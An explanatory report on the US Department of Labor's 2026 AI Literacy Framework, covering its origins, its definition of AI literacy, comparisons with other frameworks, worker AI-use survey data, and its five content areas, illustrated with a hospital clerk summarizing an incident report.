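# The US Department of Labor's AI Literacy Framework

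## What the Department issued and what led to it

The U.S. Department of Labor published the AI Literacy Framework on 13 February 2026 as voluntary guidance on what workers should know about artificial intelligence (AI) and how trainers should teach it. The Department defines AI literacy as a foundational set of competencies for using and evaluating AI responsibly. It focuses mainly on generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or code in response to instructions. The framework has five content areas, ranging from how AI works to responsible use, and seven delivery principles for teaching them, such as hands-on practice.

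The framework is voluntary. Axios reported on the day of its release, in *Labor Department unveils AI literacy framework*, that it places no new requirements on companies or workers. The Department hopes training course designers will use it as a resource. It wrote mostly to people who use public money to run or pay for such courses.

The Department issued the framework as an attachment to Training and Employment Notice 07-25. Henry Mack, the assistant secretary in charge of job training, and Taylor Stockton, the Department's chief innovation officer, signed the three-page notice. The eleven-page framework and a one-page graphic of its content areas and principles follow the notice.

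Law firms wrote to their clients about the framework in March; Ballard Spahr's *Department of Labor Issues AI Literacy Framework for Workers, Employers, and Educators* (2026), for example, came out on 9 March. Some later accounts mistook March for the month of issue. A second copy of the notice on the U.S. Department of Labor's website has the number 06-25 and the date 10 February in its embedded text, which look like leftovers from a draft. NAWDP's *DOL Cancels Several TENs and TEGLs* records that 06-25 belongs to a different notice, which cancelled a batch of older advisories.

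### The notice and the system it went to

The Department's Employment and Training Administration (ETA) funds and guides job training. Most federal job-training grants to states are made under the 2014 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). Title I of the act funds separate programs for young people, adults, and "dislocated workers", meaning people who have lost their jobs through layoffs or closures. The federal government gives the money to state workforce agencies rather than running the services itself. Local workforce boards decide how to use much of the money in their areas, and job seekers go to American Job Centers for career advice or a place on a training course. These agencies, boards and centers make up the public workforce system.

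ETA sends this system numbered advisories, including guidance letters and notices. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *ETA Advisory System Description*, a Training and Employment Guidance Letter (TEGL) transmits "policy and operational guidance" to the state and local WIOA systems. A Training and Employment Notice (TEN) announces meetings, publications or general information. ETA numbers both by program year, which runs from July to June, so TEN 07-25 is the seventh notice of program year 2025.

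The Department issued the framework in a notice, the lighter of the two forms. The notice changes no program rules and provides no funding. In it, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) only "encourages" the workforce and education systems to expand AI training and to use the framework when they design programs.

The address list has thirteen entries. The workforce entries are state workforce agencies, state workforce administrators and liaisons, the chairs and directors of state and local boards, labor commissioners, American Job Centers, and every organization with an ETA grant. The list also includes community and tribal colleges, state apprenticeship agencies, and Job Corps centers, which train disadvantaged young people. The last three entries are state educational agencies, state directors of career and technical education, and state education commissioners. The list doesn't include employers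 or individual workers, although the framework has advice for both.

### From an order about schools to a framework for workers

The policy began with an order on educating young people. On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14277, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025). The order made it national policy to promote "AI literacy and proficiency" and created a White House task force on AI education whose members included the secretary of labor. It also set deadlines, including 90 days for the secretary of education to explain how schools could use federal grants for AI.

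The order gave the secretary of labor a longer list of tasks and 120 days to act. Trump wanted more Registered Apprenticeships in AI-related occupations, which combine paid on-the-job training with classroom instruction and are approved by the Department or a state agency. The secretary was also to make AI skills a priority in ETA's competitive grants for young people, work with the National Science Foundation to find good courses and certifications, and issue guidance encouraging workforce boards to spend WIOA youth funds on AI skills. The order takes its definition of AI from an existing statute. It does not define AI literacy, and Trump did not ask any department to define it.

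The U.S. Department of Education acted first. On 22 July 2025, the ninetieth day, it sent its grantees a "Dear Colleague" letter confirming that they could spend money from existing federal programs on AI, within the programs' usual rules. K-12 Dive reported that the permitted uses include curriculum tools, tutoring, and advice on college and careers. The letter lists a few principles for responsible use, including that educators should lead and that schools should comply with privacy law. Linda McMahon, the secretary of education, also proposed making AI a priority in the department's grantmaking.

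A day later the White House published its AI Action Plan, a national strategy for AI. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the text. Most of the plan concerns innovation, infrastructure and competition with other countries. The part on workers builds on Order 14277 and a companion order about skilled trades, a connection CSET's *Promises and Progress* also makes. Under the plan, the Department and three other agencies were to make AI skills "a core objective" of education and training funds. The Department was also to house a research hub on AI's effects on the labor market and pay for rapid retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI. This part of the plan includes expanding AI literacy among its aims, but again contains no definition of the term and no instruction to produce a framework.

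The idea of a framework surfaced in August 2025 in *America's Talent Strategy*, by the U.S. Departments of Labor, Commerce, and Education. *America's Talent Strategy* harshly criticized the workforce system for several problems: similar programs with incompatible rules, data systems that do not connect, little accountability for results, and a pace of change too slow for AI. It proposed that the Department of Labor lead all federal workforce development. Among many larger proposals, it said the Department "will consider publishing a national framework" on AI literacy, with the Department of Education and the National Science Foundation as partners. This commitment was tentative, and easier to keep than merging funding streams or abolishing programs.

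The Department took the notice's statement of the framework's purpose almost unchanged from the strategy. The framework is meant to give voluntary guidance for evaluating AI literacy content and bringing it into education and workforce systems. The main addition is to the list of beneficiaries, which now includes "students, faculty and teachers" as well as youth, job seekers and workers. The partnership is harder to see because only Labor officials signed the notice, and neither the notice nor the framework mentions the National Science Foundation. McMahon did endorse the result, calling it "historic guidance" in the Department's press release of 13 February, *US Department of Labor releases AI literacy framework*.

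In the strategy, the three departments called Job Corps "a failed experiment" and proposed to eliminate it, along with the adult education program under Title II of WIOA. Six months later, the Department encouraged Job Corps centers, among others, to expand AI training.

### What changed between August and February

The last step before the framework was a guidance letter, TEGL 03-25, which ETA issued on 26 August 2025, five days after the 120-day deadline. The letter, *Encouraging the Use of Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Funding* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2025), explains how states and local boards may use WIOA money to pay for AI training. Trump's order had asked for guidance on youth funds, but ETA also covered adults and dislocated workers, which turned a policy about schooling into one about the workforce. For legal authority, ETA relied on the act's passages on digital literacy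 and treated AI skills as an extension of them.

Most of the letter is about funding, but three paragraphs discuss what AI literacy consists of and how to teach it. A comparison with the framework shows that these paragraphs are its first draft.

| Letter of August 2025 | Framework of February 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Content** | **Content areas** |
| Understanding the basics about how AI works | Understand AI Principles |
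| Exploring AI uses | Explore AI Uses |
| Prompting AI effectively | Direct AI Effectively |
| Evaluating AI outputs | Evaluate AI Outputs |
| Managing AI responsibly | Use AI Responsibly |
| **Delivery** | **Delivery principles** |
| Hands-on learning | Enable Experiential Learning |
| Contextualized learning | Embed Learning in Context |
| Complementary skills | Build Complementary Human Skills |
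| Prerequisites, such as digital literacy and broadband access | Address Prerequisites to AI Literacy |
| Progression from foundational to more advanced skills | Create Pathways for Continued Learning |
| (nothing) | Prepare Enabling Roles |
| (nothing) | Design for Agility |

ETA's August letter already contained all five content areas, in the same order, and the substance of five of the seven principles. The captions on the framework's one-page graphic also derive from the letter. ETA had written that learners should understand AI's "core concepts, capabilities, and limitations", and the graphic uses the same phrase to explain the first content area. Over the next six months, the Department mostly added detail. The framework has an explanatory paragraph and five examples under each of its twelve headings. The Department credits "extensive input" from employers, training providers, state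 and local agencies and others, but names none of them, so an outsider cannot tell whose advice shaped which part.

The framework changed two of the terms ETA had used in August. The first change replaced "prompting" AI with "directing" it, which is a broader term. A prompt is the instruction and material that a user gives to a generative AI tool. Prompting techniques are still one of the framework's five examples, but the others include giving background, supplying relevant data, and correcting the result over several rounds. The second change, from "managing" AI responsibly to "using" it responsibly, probably reflects a distinction elsewhere in the framework, where the U.S. Department of Labor treats managing and building AI systems as advanced capabilities beyond literacy. On that reading, workers would learn to use an AI tool with care in the fifth content area, and running AI systems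 would come in later training.

"Complementary skills" is the loosest match in the table, because the Department kept the heading but changed most of what it covers. In the letter, ETA grouped these skills with prerequisites and gave digital literacy, digital resilience, information literacy and broadband access as examples for the pair. In the framework, the Department made digital literacy and broadband prerequisites and used "complementary skills" for human abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and communication, along with knowledge of one's own field.

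The framework omits some of ETA's earlier points. ETA had asked that responsible use include "appropriate cybersecurity practices", but the terms cybersecurity, digital resilience and information literacy do not appear in the framework. The Department does still want workers to keep confidential data out of AI tools and to check AI outputs against trusted sources. Next to its passage on AI literacy, ETA had also listed skills from one of the Department's older competency models, including judging where other people's content comes from when AI may have made or altered it. The framework's examples cover a worker's own use of AI but not AI-made material received from others, although the notice refers readers to the collection that holds the older model.

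The two new principles are preparing enabling roles and designing for agility. The first means training the managers, instructors and career counselors who help others learn. The second means building courses whose content can change quickly as AI does. The Department treats the framework the same way, calling it a starting point, inviting comments on what works and where barriers remain, and promising regular updates.

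### A new secretary

Any such update will come from a Department under different leadership. Lori Chavez-DeRemer, who was secretary of labor when the framework came out, resigned in April 2026 after reports of a series of investigations into her alleged abuse of her position. She has denied wrongdoing, according to the Associated Press' *Trump nominates acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling to be agency's permanent chief* (2026). Her deputy, Keith Sonderling, became acting secretary. Trump announced Sonderling's nomination at the end of June, and the Senate confirmed him 47 to 41 on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Keith Sonderling as labor secretary* (2026).

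AI literacy does not seem to have been disputed during Sonderling's confirmation. In *Senate approves Trump's pick to lead the Labor Department*, Freking (2026) reported that Democrats objected to the administration's labor policies and to the Department's management of some Department of Education grant programs. Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the committee that handled the nomination, expressed confidence that Sonderling would help workers through "AI-driven changes in the workforce".

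Sonderling, who replaced the secretary who released the framework, had argued for this kind of training well before taking over. As deputy secretary, he told a technology policy conference in Washington that the administration wanted workers to have the underlying skills to use AI tools and thrive at work. MeriTalk's *DOL's Sonderling Touts AI Literacy as Key to Workforce Readiness* also describes his effort to counter fears of widespread job loss.

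## How the framework defines AI literacy and whom it addresses

*The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* defines AI literacy in one sentence, which describes competencies to "use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly". Several of these terms are narrower than they sound.

The term "competencies" comes from job training, where it means things a trainer can teach and a worker can then apply on the job. The older competency models that the U.S. Department of Labor keeps in an online clearinghouse describe the skills an industry needs. The Department explains literacy as "a foundational level of knowledge and skill", but it provides no test for whether someone has reached that level.

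In the framework, "evaluate AI technologies" mostly means checking a tool's output. The examples in the content area on evaluation concern whether an answer is accurate, complete and suited to the task. The phrase could also cover asking whether a hospital should buy a diagnostic tool, or whether a chatbot is fit to give legal advice. The Department does want workers to recognize "when and how to apply AI effectively", but the framework gives much less space to the choice of whether to use a tool.

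To use AI "responsibly" under the framework, workers should keep confidential information out of AI tools, follow their employer's AI policies, and take responsibility for whatever they produce with AI's help. The Department sets out no comparable responsibilities for the companies that make the tools.

### Why the focus is on generative AI

The Department acknowledges that AI extends beyond generative tools to include rule-based systems, which follow instructions that a person wrote in advance; machine learning models, which find patterns in data; and computer vision, which interprets images. It prioritizes generative tools because it considers them the "most transformative and widespread" applications of AI, and because many people mean generative AI when they say AI. It gives no figures for either point.

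Survey evidence offers the Department some support. In the second quarter of 2026, Gallup found that employees who use AI at work most often use it for writing and editing (51%), search or research (49%), and general help with problems (39%). Only 16% mentioned automation. A chatbot can do the top three. But people can report only the AI they know about. In *What is AI Literacy?*, Long and Magerko (2020) reviewed research on public understanding of AI and noted that users often do not recognize when they are interacting with it. For example, a warehouse worker whose shifts come from a scheduling algorithm probably wouldn't tell a pollster that they use AI at work.

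Systems of that kind barely appear in the framework. It mentions scheduling as a task that workers can give to an AI tool, but does not mention software that sets workers' hours. It does not cover hiring software, which sorts or ranks applicants, though it does suggest that career counselors learn how AI affects the job search. It lists image recognition among common AI capabilities but gives no example from a factory or warehouse. The Department does include decision-support systems that produce forecasts and risk assessments, but only considers workers who use these assessments, not workers who are assessed.

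### Literacy, proficiency and fluency

The U.S. Department of Labor notes that people sometimes use "AI proficiency" and "AI fluency" to mean higher levels of mastery and sometimes as synonyms for AI literacy. It doesn't define either term, but it uses "literacy" for the baseline that any job requires and "proficiency" for later skills, such as those specific to a role or those needed to manage complex AI systems. It doesn't use "fluency" again. On this usage, an insurance clerk who can get a decent summary of a claim from a chatbot and catch its mistakes is literate, while redesigning how the office handles claims with AI would take proficiency.

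The Department expects employers and "other stakeholders" to decide how much skill each role requires. It reasons that a general need for AI literacy is too vague to guide most workplaces, because the right skills and depth of knowledge depend on the job. That seems sensible, and a voluntary document could hardly impose levels anyway. But without common levels, certificates from different courses are hard to compare. An employer who advertises for "AI literacy" might want someone who has tried a chatbot, or someone who can check a financial analysis that a chatbot wrote.

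### Two other definitions

Long and Magerko, who worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reviewed 150 documents to establish what people without technical training should know about AI. They define AI literacy as a set of competencies that enables people to "critically evaluate AI technologies", to communicate and collaborate with AI, and to use it as a tool online, at home and at work. The Department's wording is so similar that its drafters may have known their paper, although the notice's reference list contains only government documents. The Department uses "responsibly" where Long and Magerko wrote "critically".

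The content differs more than the wording. Long and Magerko's list of 17 competencies begins with the ability to tell whether a technology uses AI. It also covers data literacy, robots and sensors, possible future uses of AI, and ethical questions including bias, privacy and employment. Their treatment of accountability is almost the reverse of the Department's. They worried that when AI helps make decisions in areas such as hiring, the people affected often can't report an error, find out the reasons or hold anyone responsible. The Department uses "accountability" to mean workers' responsibility for what they produce with AI.

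The 2020 list, which predates ChatGPT by more than two years, also has no competency for writing prompts or catching invented facts. The Department covers both at some length. Under both the list and the Department's framework, learners need digital literacy first but don't need to know how to code.

The newest of the three definitions comes from *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), a framework for primary and secondary schools from the European Union and the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* gives the final definition of AI literacy as the "technical knowledge, durable skills, and future-ready attitudes" that people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI. The OECD and the European Commission presented the final version of the framework on 18 June 2026, four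 months after the Department's framework came out. They had published a draft in May 2025, and more than 2,000 people gave feedback on it, according to the project's launch post, Rowe's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026).

The Department's definition omits attitudes such as curiosity and empathy. The schools framework also covers more kinds of AI. Pupils study generative AI and predictive AI, which uses existing data to make recommendations or forecasts. The 19 competences include comparing how AI systems consume energy and explaining how AI can amplify bias, for example when facial recognition works better for some groups than others. Pupils also learn to decide whether a task calls for AI, and Rowe adds that refusing to use it can be a responsible choice. In the last part of the framework, pupils design and improve simple AI systems, which the Department treats as a step after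 literacy.

| | Department | Long and Magerko | OECD and European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main learners | Workers, job seekers, students | People without technical training | School pupils |
| Kinds of AI | Mainly generative | Cognitive systems, machine learning, robotics | Generative and predictive |
| Giving AI instructions | A full content area | No competency | One competence |
| Bias against groups | Not covered | Covered under ethics | One competence |
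| Energy use | Not covered | Not covered | One competence |
| Designing AI | After literacy | Coding not required | Part of literacy |
| Employer's rules and confidential data | Covered | No competency | No competence |

The schools framework also has levels. In judging AI outputs, a pupil at the basic level understands why the outputs need checking, an intermediate pupil checks them against trusted sources, and an advanced pupil can justify accepting, revising or rejecting them. The OECD also plans to include media and AI literacy in PISA, its international school assessment, for the first time in 2029.

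The two governmental frameworks differ on how far using AI makes a person literate. *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the German edition of the OECD and European Union's framework, states that AI literacy is more than the ability to use AI tools and that merely interacting with them does not develop it. The Department considers direct, hands-on use the most effective way to learn. These positions are compatible if the exercises make people check and compare the results, as many of the Department's examples do, but a course that only provides chatbot accounts would satisfy neither framework.

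Some of the Department's omissions are easier to defend for job seekers. A job seeker may have only an afternoon to learn about AI, and knowing what not to paste into a chatbot is probably more urgent for that person than comparing the energy use of different systems. But the definition also covers students, and the Department sent the notice to state education officials. The narrower definition is harder to justify for schools, which have years to teach pupils about AI.

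### First steps for the four audiences

The Department addresses separate advice to workers, employers, education and training providers, and state and local agencies.

The Department suggests that workers start by trying an AI tool on a routine task, such as drafting emails, summarizing reports or organizing data, and compare the result with how they would normally do the work, noticing where the tool saves time and where their own judgment matters. It then suggests exploring tools specific to their industry, reading job postings to see what employers expect, and looking for further training. It briefly mentions that some workers may fear for their jobs, and responds that AI literacy can make them more productive and help them advance.

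This advice is good for someone with a desk job but less helpful for a roofer. A worker who follows these steps might also paste a confidential report into a public chatbot before finding out whether the employer allows it, because the warnings about confidential data and workplace policies come several pages later, in the content area on responsible use.

Employers should start by reviewing where AI tools are already appearing in their business, perhaps in writing reports or answering customers. They should then identify the tasks where AI could help employees, decide what level of literacy each role needs, let staff practice on common tasks, and give them clear internal guidance on appropriate use. Only about a third of workers who use AI at least monthly say their employer provided formal training, according to *AI and Time at Work*, a Northeastern University survey (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues,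 2026).

Education and training providers include community colleges, online platforms and Registered Apprenticeship programs. The Department wants them to review existing courses for places to add AI literacy, then add hands-on work with AI tools in the learner's own field and exercises in judging the results. They can teach AI literacy as a separate module or build it into what they already offer. The Department recognizes that many providers don't know what content to teach, how to assess competency, or how to keep up with the technology. The framework has a good deal on content and on keeping courses current, but very little on assessment.

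The Department asks state and local agencies to first find out how workers and employers in their region are adopting AI. The agencies can then add AI literacy to the workshops, orientations and career advice they already offer, which is cheaper than creating a new program. The Department also asks them to make sure their own staff can discuss AI tools with the people they serve.

Much of this advice relies on employers. Providers should ask local employers which tools matter, agencies should ask them which skills are in demand, and workers should read their job postings. This works only if employers know what they want, and many may not. In August 2026, 26% of US employees said their organization had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of regularly updated survey results. Some employers may have plans they haven't shared with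 staff, but such plans would be of little use to a community college.

### Will every worker need AI literacy?

The U.S. Department of Labor predicts in the framework's opening paragraph that "every worker will need baseline AI literacy skills to succeed", whatever their industry or occupation. It does not say when this will happen or cite any labor-market data.

Around half of American workers use AI at work rarely or never, according to two surveys. Gallup's latest findings, which Kemp (2026) reported in November in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, show that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year. Gallup counts 32% as frequent users, meaning they use it a few times a week or more, and 16% use it daily. Lazer and colleagues surveyed 20,275 workers in the summer of 2026 and found that 45% use AI for work at least once a month. Their online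 sample wasn't random and included self-employed and gig workers, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

AI use also varies widely between jobs. Daily use is 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks. In late 2025, Gallup found that 66% of employees whose jobs can be done remotely used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 32% of other employees. Lazer and colleagues report that 74% of workers with a graduate degree use AI monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. Many people who visit an American Job Center are probably looking for the kinds of work where AI use is still low.

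Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that 45% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2025, up eight points from a year earlier. Daily use rose from 10% to 16% over the same period. If the total kept rising by eight points a year, it would take about seven years to reach everyone, and growth could well slow as AI spreads to jobs with less obvious uses for it.

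Even a perfect count of users would not show how many people need AI skills. The 53% includes people who have a chatbot polish a memo a few times a year and could manage without it. A job seeker who has never tried AI might lose an opening to someone who has. Employers can also create the need by raising their expectations. Among workers who say almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, 66% told Lazer and colleagues that their employer has expected more work since AI became available, compared with 25% of those who say only a few people use it. Workplaces with heavy AI use may be more demanding for other reasons, but a worker there could still fall behind without AI.

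The prediction also depends on what AI literacy includes. A home health aide may not need to prompt a chatbot at work for years, but an employer could still use AI to screen the aide's application or set the aide's hours. If literacy includes recognizing and questioning such systems, as it does for Long and Magerko, the Department could make a strong case that nearly every worker already needs it. The Department's definition centers on generative tools that workers operate themselves, so its prediction holds only if those tools become important in almost every job.

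## The five content areas: what workers are meant to learn

The U.S. Department of Labor divides AI literacy into five content areas: how AI works, what people use it for, how to instruct it, how to check what it produces, and how to use it responsibly. The framework describes most of its 25 example topics in only one sentence each, so course designers have to supply much of the substance.

In an invented example, a hospital clerk has to turn a four-page report on a patient's fall into a one-page summary for the hospital's safety committee, and wants an AI tool to write the first draft. This ordinary office task draws on all five content areas. Responsible use comes first here, though the Department lists it last, because the clerk has to decide whether the report may go into the tool at all. The report contains the patient's name, record number and injuries. Federal health privacy law generally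 bars a hospital from giving such details to an outside company unless the company has signed an agreement to protect them. In this example, the hospital has such an agreement for one AI tool and its policy lets clerks use that tool for incident reports, so the clerk can go ahead.

### Understand AI principles

This area covers how AI finds patterns and works with probabilities, the capabilities and "modalities" of AI tools, training and inference, the hallucinations that make AI less accurate, and the role of people in designing and overseeing it. The Department wants workers to have the vocabulary and "mental models" to understand how today's tools operate, but doesn't expect technical mastery.

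The model inside a text tool is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and have it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the tokens that actually came next higher probabilities. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can produce grammatical, informed and often well-reasoned text. Developers then train it further, a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and behave like an assistant.

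Inference happens when the clerk presses Enter. The model calculates the probabilities for the next word, the tool picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The model's internal numbers no longer change at this stage, so a model that finished training in the spring has no information about a form the hospital introduced in the summer, unless the clerk pastes it in or the tool looks it up. If the clerk corrects a mistake, the correction affects the rest of that conversation but doesn't change the model, so a colleague may run into the same mistake the next day.

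The Department describes training as the stage that builds the model and inference as the stage that delivers the results. That is still correct, but inference now matters more than this description suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI's capabilities and risks, improvements used to come mostly from larger models and more training data, but now come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. The clerk may therefore get a better summary from the same tool by choosing a setting that gives it longer to work.

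One prompt can give different outputs because the tool usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities set by the model. Suppose a draft begins "The patient was found", and the model gives "on" a probability of 0.6, "lying" 0.3 and "beside" 0.1. The chance that two runs both pick "on" is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Adding 0.09 for "lying" and 0.01 for "beside" gives a 46% chance that they pick the same word. Once they pick different words, each run continues from its own text, and the drafts can become increasingly different. Most words in a summary are more predictable than this, but a one-page draft has several hundred words at which two runs could diverge.

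Even when programmers turn off the random draw, so that the tool always picks the most probable word, its answers can vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to a one followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. AI services process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the tool picks, so the clerk's summary can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

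A worker who understood this would not treat a changed answer as a malfunction. They would also know that asking again is a weak way to check a fact, because a mistake with a high probability will keep appearing in the answers.

Hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI tool presents as fact, come from the same process. Training makes the model good at producing probable text, and a false statement can be probable. Most reports of falls mention that a nurse took the patient's blood pressure, so the summary may mention it too, even if the original report does not. The invented sentence will read as smoothly as the true ones around it, so the clerk can't find it by looking for awkward or hesitant writing.

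The other two topics are modalities and human design. "Modalities" are the formats a tool can take in or produce, such as text, images and audio. The clerk could upload a photograph of a handwritten report, for example, though the tool might misread the handwriting as well as mis-summarize the contents. The Department also wants workers to know that people design these systems, deciding on their data, goals and "parameters". In machine learning, that term usually means a model's internal numbers, which nobody chooses by hand, so the Department probably means settings. If the hospital's IT staff have set the tool to keep its answers short, that could be why the summary leaves things out.

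### Explore AI uses

The Department lists five kinds of AI use: productivity tools, information support, creative assistance, task-specific applications and decision-support systems. Its examples include drafting documents, answering questions, suggesting names, transcribing audio and producing forecasts. It wants workers to see enough real applications to judge when AI can help and where people are still essential.

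Summarizing the fall report is a productivity use. Asking the tool what hospitals normally do about bed alarms is information support. Asking how likely the patient is to fall again uses the tool to support a medical decision. The clerk could do all three in the same window, but they carry different risks. The clerk can check the summary against the report, but would need to find a reliable source to check the answer about bed alarms. The clerk cannot check the forecast, and a wrong one could affect the patient's care.

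A worker who had learned this area well could sort tasks this way before starting them. The Department's five topics help only partly, because they describe what AI can do but include no tasks it does badly.

### Direct AI effectively

This area covers contextual framing, prompting techniques, supplying relevant input data, iterating on outputs, and avoiding vague or misleading prompts. Instead of pasting in the report and typing "summarize this", the clerk could write a better prompt by specifying that the summary is for the safety committee, should fit on one page, should give events in order with their times, and should name a cause only if the report does. The clerk could also attach an earlier summary the committee liked.

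A misleading prompt can do more damage than a vague one. If the clerk asks the tool to explain how the nurse's mistake led to the fall, the tool may well write a convincing account of a mistake the report never mentions.

Iterating means improving the result through follow-up prompts, such as asking the tool to restore a missing detail. The full framework puts this under directing AI, but the Department's one-page graphic puts it under evaluating outputs. Either place makes sense, since a worker has to notice that a detail is missing before asking for it.

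Recent research suggests that some prompting techniques are losing their value as models improve. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) describes tests of an elaborate prompt, with rules meant to prevent common-sense errors, on school math problems across three generations of models. The rules helped a mid-range model but hurt a more advanced one, which took them too literally. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) examines the well-known technique of telling a model to think step by step. On the same kind of math problems, this helped small models only modestly, much less than earlier researchers had found, though well-chosen examples could still help.

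The decline varies by model. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of three families on programming tasks. Adding two examples of what the code should do helped the older GPT-3.5 Turbo solve about 10% more tasks than with a plain request, but helped the newer GPT-4o solve only about 3% more. Among small Qwen models, the examples hurt the older model and helped the newer one. GPT-4o still benefited from longer prompts that included both correct and incorrect reasoning, solving 89 to 91 of 195 tasks with them, compared with 81 to 84 with a plain request.

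None of these researchers tested office writing, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the clerk's tool. In the earlier study that Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated, prompts helped most clearly when they contained examples or specified the inputs the code had to accept. Telling the model to act like a good software developer made no significant difference to whether the code worked. A better model may no longer need special phrasing, but the clerk still has to tell it who will read the summary and what the committee wants from it.

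On this evidence, providing context and relevant data should stay useful longer than most prompting techniques. The Department's fairly plain advice on technique is to write clearly, break instructions into steps, and specify the format. That advice will probably stay useful longer than a list of phrases said to improve output, and a short course could cover it in a few minutes.

### Evaluate AI outputs

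The topics here are checking facts, judging whether an output is complete and clear, finding missing steps and faulty logic, asking whether the result fits the "strategic intent" behind the task, and using human judgment. These checks catch different mistakes. Suppose, according to the report, a nurse found the patient at 2:40, a doctor arrived at 3:10, the floor was wet and the bed alarm was off. If the draft has the doctor arriving at 2:40, it is inaccurate. If it leaves out the alarm, it is incomplete. If it says the patient slipped on the wet floor, its logic is faulty, because the report doesn't give a cause. A draft without these mistakes could still miss its purpose, which is roughly what the Department means by strategic intent. For example, a page about who was on duty wouldn't help the committee, which wants to know what to fix.

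Human judgment includes using knowledge that the clerk has and the tool lacks. For example, staff on this ward might write "alarm off" when a nurse has responded to an alarm and silenced it, which would change what the report means. Judgment also includes knowing the limits of one's expertise. The clerk can check the summary against the report but can't tell whether the doctor examined the patient properly, so a nurse or doctor should review anything the summary implies about treatment.

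In its framework, the U.S. Department of Labor tells workers to check outputs against trusted sources but does not discuss how long this takes. Suppose a summary makes 20 factual statements, each with a 98% chance of being right, and that errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one summary in three would contain an error. A quick spot check would not help much, because if a summary contains one error, checking five statements at random will find it only a quarter of the time.

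Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because a tool that confuses two patients could get ten statements wrong at once. If errors cluster like this, fewer drafts contain errors for the same overall error rate, but those drafts have more of them.

A full check might take the clerk ten minutes, at 30 seconds per statement. If writing the summary by hand takes 30 minutes and getting a draft from the tool takes five, the clerk still saves 15 minutes. The committee might also want a memo on whether bed alarms prevent falls. That memo might contain 20 statements too, but if the clerk needs three minutes to trace each one to a source, the check takes an hour, and the clerk might have been quicker without AI. Workers can therefore use how easy the output is to check as a good guide to which tasks to give the tool. The Department treats choosing uses and evaluating outputs as separate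 subjects, but a trainer would do well to teach them together.

### Use AI responsibly

The last area covers protecting sensitive information, following the employer's AI rules, avoiding misuse, taking more care where the risks are higher, and staying accountable for the results.

The clerk settled at the start whether sensitive information could be entered, which depended on the tool as much as on the data. The hospital might allow incident reports in the tool it pays for and forbid them in a free chatbot from the same company, because the free service may keep the text or use it to train future models. Deleting the patient's name would not necessarily make the free chatbot safe, because a neighbor could still work out who the patient is from a date, a ward and an unusual injury.

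The Department says workers should understand what types of data to keep out of AI tools, but it doesn't list those types or explain how to compare different tools' terms. Most workers will need their employer to do both. If the employer has no policy, the cautious choice is to keep confidential material out of the tool and ask the employer.

The Department's examples of misuse are plagiarism, impersonation and harm, and it wants workers to know how to report problems. The clerk would misuse the tool by having it write a witness statement in a nurse's name. Accounting for context-specific risk means being more careful when mistakes could do more harm. A wrong time in an incident summary could lead the committee to blame the wrong shift, while the same mistake in a cafeteria notice would only be an annoyance.

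Finally, the Department holds workers accountable for "the decisions and outputs they produce with AI tools", so the clerk can't excuse a wrong summary by saying the AI wrote it. The clerk should be able to explain which tool they used, what they checked, and who reviewed the medical details.

This rule is reasonable if the clerk has time to follow it. If the hospital expects 40 summaries a day, checking them at ten minutes each would take almost seven hours. The clerk would then be responsible for errors that the hospital's schedule made hard to catch.

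### When the tool is an agent

In all five areas, the Department has in mind a worker who writes a prompt, reads the answer and revises it. The framework doesn't mention agents, AI systems that use software tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. An agent may work for hours, sending messages or changing files before its user has read anything.

Delegation of this kind was already growing before the framework came out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Users delegated a task to it in 39% of interactions in August 2025, up from 27% that January.

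The Department could defend the omission. Few of the AI users in Gallup's survey mentioned automation, and the Department leaves the management of complex AI systems to later training. But a beginner can start using an agent on the first day, without advanced training. Nama (2026), in *Agentic Literacy Debt*, points out that users typically give an agent access to their email, calendar or financial accounts by pressing a single "Allow" button.

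Suppose the hospital gives the clerk an agent that can read the incident database and send email. The clerk tells it to summarize the month's 60 reports and send the summaries to the committee. Some of the framework's lessons still apply. As with the chatbot, the clerk needs to tell the agent who will read the summaries and what they should contain. Patient data still needs protection, and the clerk is responsible for what reaches the committee.

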